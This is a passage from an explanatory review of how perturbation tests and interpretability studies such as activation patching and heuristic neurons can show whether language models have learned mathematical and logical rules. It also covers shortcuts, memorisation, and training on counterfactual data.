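The *MATH-Perturb* leaderboard later added DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from early 2025. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tests models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on problems whose formulas hold only under certain conditions. When a problem stated a condition that ruled out the usual formula, models often used the formula anyway. Some of these conditions were outside the range where the formula applies, and others were physically impossible.

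The strongest models made subtler mistakes. In a problem about how pollution spreads through the air, GPT-5.5 named one published method for estimating the spread but used values from another. The rest of its solution was correct, and a grader who checked only the named method would have missed the mistake.

After removing faulty problems, the researchers found that different models all used the same wrong method on some of the hardest remaining problems, while their mistakes on others had little in common. One would expect a shared wrong method if models follow a familiar procedure without checking whether it applies. Scattered mistakes fit better with a problem that is too hard for them. Researchers could sort the wrong answers to the hard edits in *MATH-Perturb* the same way, without having to judge what a model remembered.

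## What can a score gap reveal about learned rules?

A score gap describes a model's answers. Inferring from it which rules the model has learned requires further assumptions, and most disputes over these experiments are about whether those assumptions hold.

### What a gap refutes

Suppose a model applies the correct rule to both versions of every problem. We can expect equal scores only if it also reads both versions as the researcher intended, carries out each step reliably, and faces equal difficulty in both. The prediction therefore has four parts:

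rule and reading and execution and equal difficulty → equal scores.

A score gap too large to be due to chance shows that at least one of the four assumptions is false, but not which one. Ambiguous distractors can violate the assumption about reading, larger numbers the one about execution, and the hard edits in *MATH-Perturb* the one about difficulty. In each case, a model could have learned the rule and still lose points.

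Psychologists and linguists separate *competence*, the knowledge or ability itself, from *performance*, what someone does on a given occasion. A nervous student may fail a test on material she knows. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) introduces the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of always treating a model's failure as proof that it lacks the competence. In an example from *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a model may receive "strawberry" as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", so its trouble counting the letters is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

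*Line Goes Up?* (2025) draws a much stronger conclusion from adversarial tests and studies of models' internals. It argues that language models consistently fail to learn the structure of their tasks and rely on heuristics that generalise poorly. So far as this conclusion rests on score gaps, it assumes that the gaps occur because the model hasn't learned the rule, which is justified only after checking the other three assumptions. But if every failure can be blamed on a different outside factor, the claim that a model has learned the rule can never be proved wrong. Each factor therefore needs its own test, such as the human comparison in *GSM-Identity*.

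Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, designed such a test for execution. In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The researchers asked models for the answer (10), for the expression alone (12 × 50/60), for an expression in letters when the problem gives x dollars and y minutes, and for the value of an expression they were given. Without a chain of thought, the models were much better at writing the expression than at calculating its value. Writing out the steps raised the average scores of four models by 62.8 points on the full problems and 58.7 on the calculations, but by only 6.7 on the expressions in letters.

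Cheng and colleagues suggest that the drops in other researchers' perturbation tests may also come mainly from arithmetic. They did not measure this, and the models in most of those tests could write out their steps, which makes arithmetic much easier. The models they tested also made many mistakes in setting up the problems. Llama-3-8B got 45.7% of the algebraic expressions right, and the much larger Qwen2.5-32B got 76.8%. Researchers could settle the question for a particular test by asking models for the expression on both the original and the altered problem. If the expressions are equally accurate and only the final answers get worse, the drop comes from arithmetic.

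### Why equal scores prove little

A model can score equally well on original and changed problems because it has learned the rule, or because it uses a shortcut that still works after the changes. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) describes such a shortcut in its own test. A model reads statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and "Bob is in front of Carl", in random order, and must say whether one person is in front of another. The question is always about the two people at the ends of the line. The person at the front appears in only one statement, which always puts them ahead of someone. A model that finds this statement can answer correctly without linking any statements, even in a line of 1,024 people.

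Scores can also be similar when many individual results flip in both directions, as with the renamed Putnam problems. GPT-5-mini got 70.0% of the original questions right and 72.0% of the versions with some statements phrased the other way round ("Bob is behind Amy"), which is not a significant difference. But it got exactly one question right in 32.9% of the pairs. Some of these flips are probably ordinary run-to-run variation.

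Training on the same or similar problems may also produce stability. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, studied models trained by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for right answers. They removed key information from problems and reworded what was left. The models' internal states varied less with the wording for training problems than for new ones, but changed more when the key information was removed. One would expect this of memorized problems, which a model can recognise in other words as long as the key details are there. The evidence is limited because the comparison for each model used 30 training problems and 30 from the 2026 AIME, and the two groups may differ in style as well as familiarity.

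Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets "only have negative predictive power". Failing one shows that a model gives wrong answers near some test example, but passing doesn't show that it is correct on every nearby example, because nobody can write and label them all. Contrast consistency is therefore an upper limit on how well the model matches the correct boundary. Gardner and colleagues point out that ordinary test sets and other perturbation tests have the same weakness.

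### Passing can still be evidence

If "negative predictive power" means that passing can't prove a model has the rule, Gardner and colleagues are right. It would be wrong to conclude that passing tells us nothing. By Bayes' rule, each result changes the odds between two explanations according to how well each predicted it:

new odds of rule against shortcut = old odds × P(pass | rule) / P(pass | shortcut).

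Suppose a model that has learned the rule passes a test of any new kind of change with probability 0.95, allowing for occasional errors, while a model using some unknown shortcut passes with probability 0.5. If the tests are independent, passing ten different kinds multiplies the odds that the model has learned the rule by (0.95/0.5)¹⁰, or about 610. Someone who started at 10 to 1 against this should end at about 61 to 1 in favour.

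Passing ten tests of the same kind may be no evidence that a model has learned the correct rule. If all ten rename the characters and the shortcut doesn't use names, a model with the shortcut passes every time. A model with the correct rule that passes each test 95% of the time would pass all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6, so ten passes slightly favour the shortcut. Evidence for the rule comes from changes that would probably have broken a shortcut, so a researcher who doesn't know the shortcut has to vary the changes widely.

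By the same calculation, one failure may mean little. With nine passes and one failure, the factor is (0.95/0.5)⁹ × 0.05/0.5, or about 32, which still favours the rule. With these probabilities, a model that has the rule would fail at least one of ten tests about 40% of the time.

A shortcut that works after one change often works after similar ones, so real tests are rarely independent and the true factors would be smaller. Passing any number of tests also can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same results on all of them. For example, if every test uses numbers below 1,000, a rule that works only below 1,000 will score the same as a general one.

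Open research problems are an extreme case of unforeseen questions. In 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz saw a completely new construction in it. AI systems therefore can't do all their mathematics by recalling stored answers, but such a proof doesn't measure how often a system fails when someone changes a small detail of an easier problem.

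### No rule, a narrow rule or an unreliable rule

"The model hasn't learned the rule" can mean at least three things. The model may have no rule and only recall answers. It may have a rule of narrow scope, which gives right answers for some class of problems, such as those with familiar notation or those where "left" happens to mean subtraction. Or it may have a general rule and apply it unreliably, as people do when they add long columns of numbers. These explanations predict different patterns:

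| | Changes that preserve the mathematics | New numbers, same method | Edits that need a new method | The same problem again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, only recall | Little loss while the problem is recognisable | Near-total failure, often with the original answer | Near-total failure, often with the original answer | The same answer |
| Narrow rule | No loss inside its scope, a sharp loss outside | No loss until the numbers leave its scope | The old method applied to the new problem | The same mistake |
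| General rule, applied unreliably | Flips in both directions, with little net gap | A loss that grows with the amount of calculation | A loss in line with the added difficulty, with varied mistakes | Different mistakes |

Total scores are rarely enough to tell these patterns apart. The researcher also needs the wrong answers, several attempts at each problem, and some idea of how hard each version is. A model may also mix the patterns, recalling one problem, using a narrow rule on another and making a slip on a third. MetaMath-13B's accuracy collapsed on problems from its own training data with the numbers changed, which looks like recall, but the model still solved some of the new versions.

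Jiang and Zhai found that accuracy changed with the wording even when the ordering rule stayed the same, which fits a narrow learned rule. GPT-4.1 got 93.1% right when the people stood in front of or behind one another, but 70.9% when "left" and "right" replaced "front" and "behind" and the order of people stayed the same. It answered "yes" to 78% of the left-right questions, although "yes" was correct for only half. Qwen3.5-27B got 87.1% right with made-up comparatives (words playing the role of "taller"). With made-up directions, its accuracy on the reworded versions was only 54.6%, close to guessing, even when the prompt explained which words were opposites.

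Other results in the same study better fit a model that has learned the rule but applies it unreliably. GPT-5.4 answered 77.1% of the original front-behind questions correctly when it answered immediately, 97.7% with a little reasoning first and 99.9% with a lot. Extra reasoning shouldn't help a model that lacks the rule. But with 2,048 people in the line and a lot of reasoning, it answered 94.0% of the originals correctly and 65.0% of the reworded versions. It had not run out of space for its answers. The researchers had also changed how they presented these longer problems, so length alone may not explain the lower scores.

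### Heuristics inside the model

Researchers can also look for the rule inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of *layers*. Besides attention heads, each layer contains *neurons*, small units that respond to particular patterns at one position in the text. In *activation patching*, a researcher copies part of the model's internal state on one problem into the model's run on another problem and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the copied component plays some part in producing the answer.

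Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used this method on four models, mainly Llama3-8B. The models completed arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" in a single step, with every number between 0 and 1,000. The researchers first identified the parts of the model that matter for these problems, then the individual neurons involved. About 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

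These neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the probability of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, when the result has certain digits, or when the two numbers are the same. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern, and they call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

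Several crude patterns can together produce an exact answer. Suppose that one neuron makes a model more likely to answer with a number from 150 to 180, another with a number ending in 8, and a third with a number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 fits all three patterns, so the model can answer 226 − 68 correctly even though none of these neurons performs subtraction.

To check that the patterns matter, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on sums that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, a larger drop than on sums that didn't fit. Sums that the model got wrong also had plenty of matching neurons, but on average the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker than for sums it got right. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics already accounted for most of the arithmetic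 at the earliest training stage with good performance, so they had apparently not replaced a proper algorithm.

As far as this method can detect, the model has no single procedure for subtraction like the one children learn. But a collection of narrow rules that covered every pair of numbers up to 1,000 would pass every perturbation test in that range. If the rules missed some pairs, the model would make scattered mistakes that look like unreliable use of a general rule. To tell narrow rules from a general one using scores, a test must include numbers far outside the usual range.

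The finding also has limits. The researchers chose the types of pattern by eye and counted a neuron as a match if its overlap with the pattern exceeded 60%, so a matching neuron could still respond to other things. The models they studied store a number like 226 as one token, and Nikankin and colleagues point out that a model that reads digits separately might do arithmetic differently. A model that writes out its working can do a long calculation in small steps. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) lists other studies that found more structured, digit-by-digit mechanisms, and reports that a unified account is still missing.

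Most importantly for word problems, the sums already include the operation, so how a model calculates 12 − 5 does not show how it decides that a story calls for subtraction.

### From the story to the operation

Cheng and colleagues found evidence that choosing the operation is a distinct step. In Llama-3-8B, information about the operation reached the end of the problem at around layers 13 and 14, information about the numbers reached it at layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began at about layer 18. The researchers then copied the internal state from a problem whose answer was x − y into one whose answer was 5 + 3, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 2. The source problem had no numbers, so the copied state can't have contained a finished answer. The model must have received something like "subtract" and applied it to 5 and 3. This is good evidence that the model represents the operation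 separately from the story and the numbers, though only in problems with one or two steps.

Qu and Gomes, who traced distractor failures to the choice of operations, found a similar sequence in the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Before layer 22 of 80, a simple classifier could use the model's state just before the answer to identify whether a given name or object was in the story, with 78% accuracy. From layer 22 on, it did little better than guessing. The numbers became readable from that state only at layer 40. If the names have dropped out by the time the model plans its operations, renaming the characters should have little effect on accuracy. But this analysis used only problems that the model had solved, so it describes only what happens when the model succeeds.

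Naganna, Sijan and Kalita extended the work on heuristics to different formats in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026). They gave three small Llama models the same arithmetic problems as symbols, Python code and word problems. Accuracy varied widely with the format. Llama-3-8B got 96.9% of the multiplications right in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in words. Yet much of the computation in all three formats relied on a common group of neurons.

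The researchers then took problems that a model had solved when they were written as code or in words but failed when they were written in symbols. They copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activity of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from a different state of the same mechanism, not from separate mechanisms for each format.

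The shared neurons support that conclusion, but the repairs are weaker evidence than they appear. Both runs have the same correct answer, and the copied neurons are in the later layers, where that answer forms, so the copying may have only transferred the finished answer. It doesn't show that the model could have calculated the answer from the symbols. The original mistake may have happened earlier, when the model processed the numbers or the operation.

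### Tracing the flips in *Fragile Reasoning*

Han and colleagues also looked inside their three models for the cause of the flips in the 677 pairs of GSM8K problems. Changing a format, such as "$5" to "5 dollars", did far more damage than changing a name:

| | Flips after a change of name | Flips after a change of number format | Flips repaired by patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 |
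| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 |

The 63.1% flip rate is somewhat suspect. A flip requires a correct answer to the original and a wrong answer to the variant, so Mistral-7B must have solved at least 63.1% of those originals and at most 36.9% of the variants. An earlier version of the model solved only about 40% of the originals in the GSM-Symbolic studies. The newer version may be better, but the apparent harm from "5 dollars" is large enough to justify checking the altered prompts and the grading for errors.

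To find where the two runs diverge, the researchers read off the model's most likely next token at every layer. In pairs that flipped, the difference appeared two or three layers earlier on average than in pairs that didn't, and it tended to grow from layer to layer. But a measure of this growth predicted flips only modestly, scoring at most 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

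They then patched the states at the changed positions with those from the original problem, one layer at a time. Because this repaired most of the Llama-3-8B flips and hardly any of the other models' flips, they call Llama's failures "localized", Mistral's "distributed" and Qwen's "entangled". But a patch in the first few layers should almost turn the altered problem back into the original, so it ought to repair many flips in any model. Qwen's result of 0 out of 60 may mean that the patches didn't line up with the text, since "$5" and "5 dollars" can take up different numbers of tokens.

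In another experiment, which may be more informative, they switched off the neurons in one layer at a time, without copying anything from the original problem. Switching off one of the layers restored the right answer in 29 of the 60 Qwen flips and 46 of the 60 Llama-3-8B flips. Removing part of a model can't add knowledge of how to solve a problem. The models were probably already close to the right answer in these cases, so an arbitrary disturbance was enough to correct them. With about 30 layers to try, some repairs were probably also luck. Both explanations fit better with models that apply a rule unreliably than with models that lack it.

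The researchers also tried to repair the models by adding a correction to the internal states or retraining a few layers. Their best methods fixed 12.2% of the flips in Llama-3-8B, 7.2% in Qwen2.5-7B and 5.2% in Mistral-7B. They present these results as support for dividing the failures into three types. But if small disturbances can undo a flip, a random correction might also fix some, and they report no such control. The study covers only models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and the patching and switching-off experiments used only the first 60 flips from each model.

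### What closing the gap by training shows

If a model does badly on altered problems, an obvious remedy is to train it on some. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, did this with film reviews. They paid people to edit each review just enough to turn a positive one negative or the reverse. Then they trained classifiers on the originals, or on the originals together with the edited versions, which they call *counterfactually augmented data*. These are the accuracies, in percent, of BERT and of a simpler network:

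| Training data | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews | Simpler network, original reviews | Simpler network, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 87.4 | 82.2 | 79.3 | 55.7 |
| 3,400 originals | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.4 | 59.6 |
| 1,700 originals and their edited versions | 88.5 | 95.1 | 81.5 | 92.0 |

Adding more original reviews to the training data did little to close the gap, but including the edited versions reversed it, so that both classifiers did better on the edited reviews than on the originals. Learning to judge opinions doesn't explain why the edited reviews became easier. The classifiers may also have learned the editors' habits, such as inserting "bad" or "great". BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time.

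Some of the improvement carried over to unedited text. When Kaushik and colleagues tested two BERT models on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp texts, the one trained with edited reviews scored 4 or 5 points higher than the one trained on 3,400 original reviews. The simpler network gained 8 to 17 points.

The method worked less well on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained one model on 8,300 original and edited pairs and another on 8,300 ordinary pairs. The two models did about equally well on sentence pairs from other sources. When the researchers added "and false is not true" to sentences, which doesn't change their meaning, the model trained on edited pairs did worse. Its training may have strengthened an existing association between the word "no" and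 contradiction.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found a likely reason. They sorted the edits to SNLI by kind, trained models on one kind at a time and tested them on the others. Each training set had 1,400 examples. Here are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Training data | Test: replaced words | Test: inserted words | Test: added or removed negation |
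|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |

Training on one kind of edit improved results on that kind and worsened them on the others. The model trained on inserted words gained 4.4 points on inserted words but lost 14.3 on negation, a loss that testing only on inserted words would miss. If every edit changes only a verb, such as "eating" to "drinking", a model can learn to look only at verbs, and will then miss a change from two children to three. Joshi and He prove that, in a simple linear version of the problem, training on such partial edits can be worse than training without edits. This happens when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the relevant signal, measured by the squared length of the vector of feature averages.

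The effect isn't universal. Training on edits that replaced whole phrases, which is a broad category, also helped with some other kinds of edit. On a set of yes-or-no questions, training on replaced words helped with several kinds. With the size of the training set fixed, a greater variety of edits improved accuracy on outside data. All these experiments tested small classifiers on language tasks, so they don't show how much transfer to expect from a current model in mathematics.

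### Withholding a kind of change

A model's improvement on the kind of change it was trained on is weak evidence that it learned a rule. Before training, a model with a shortcut would probably fail the altered problems, so passing them would be evidence of a rule. After training on many problems altered in the same way, a model with a new shortcut will pass about as often as a model with the rule, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1. Gardner and colleagues did not provide matching contrast sets for training because such sets could give models new simple patterns to exploit.

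A better test uses a kind of change that never appeared in training. For example, researchers could train a model on pencil problems in which the names and numbers vary, then test it on problems where "left" no longer means subtraction. Testing it on unseen names and numbers would be much weaker, because the model has already trained on that kind of change.

Jiang and Zhai also trained models on their ordering tasks. Fine-tuning on correct answers transferred little to held-out material. Reinforcement learning transferred better, but many failures remained. *Seirênes* (2026) trains models on problems with distracting hints, then tests them on *MATH-Perturb*, which changes the problem itself, and on other problems with new distractors. The *MATH-Perturb* results can show whether the training carries over to a different kind of change, while the results with new distractors mainly show whether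 the model has learned to deal with distractors in general.

A withheld kind of change is a good test only while it stays out of the training data. Once a benchmark is public, developers may train on it, or on problems generated in the same way, knowingly or not. Researchers can choose the withheld changes before training starts, keep them private and report results for each kind separately. If the model improves on all of them, it has learned more than how to handle the specific changes it trained on, although it may still rely on a broader shortcut.
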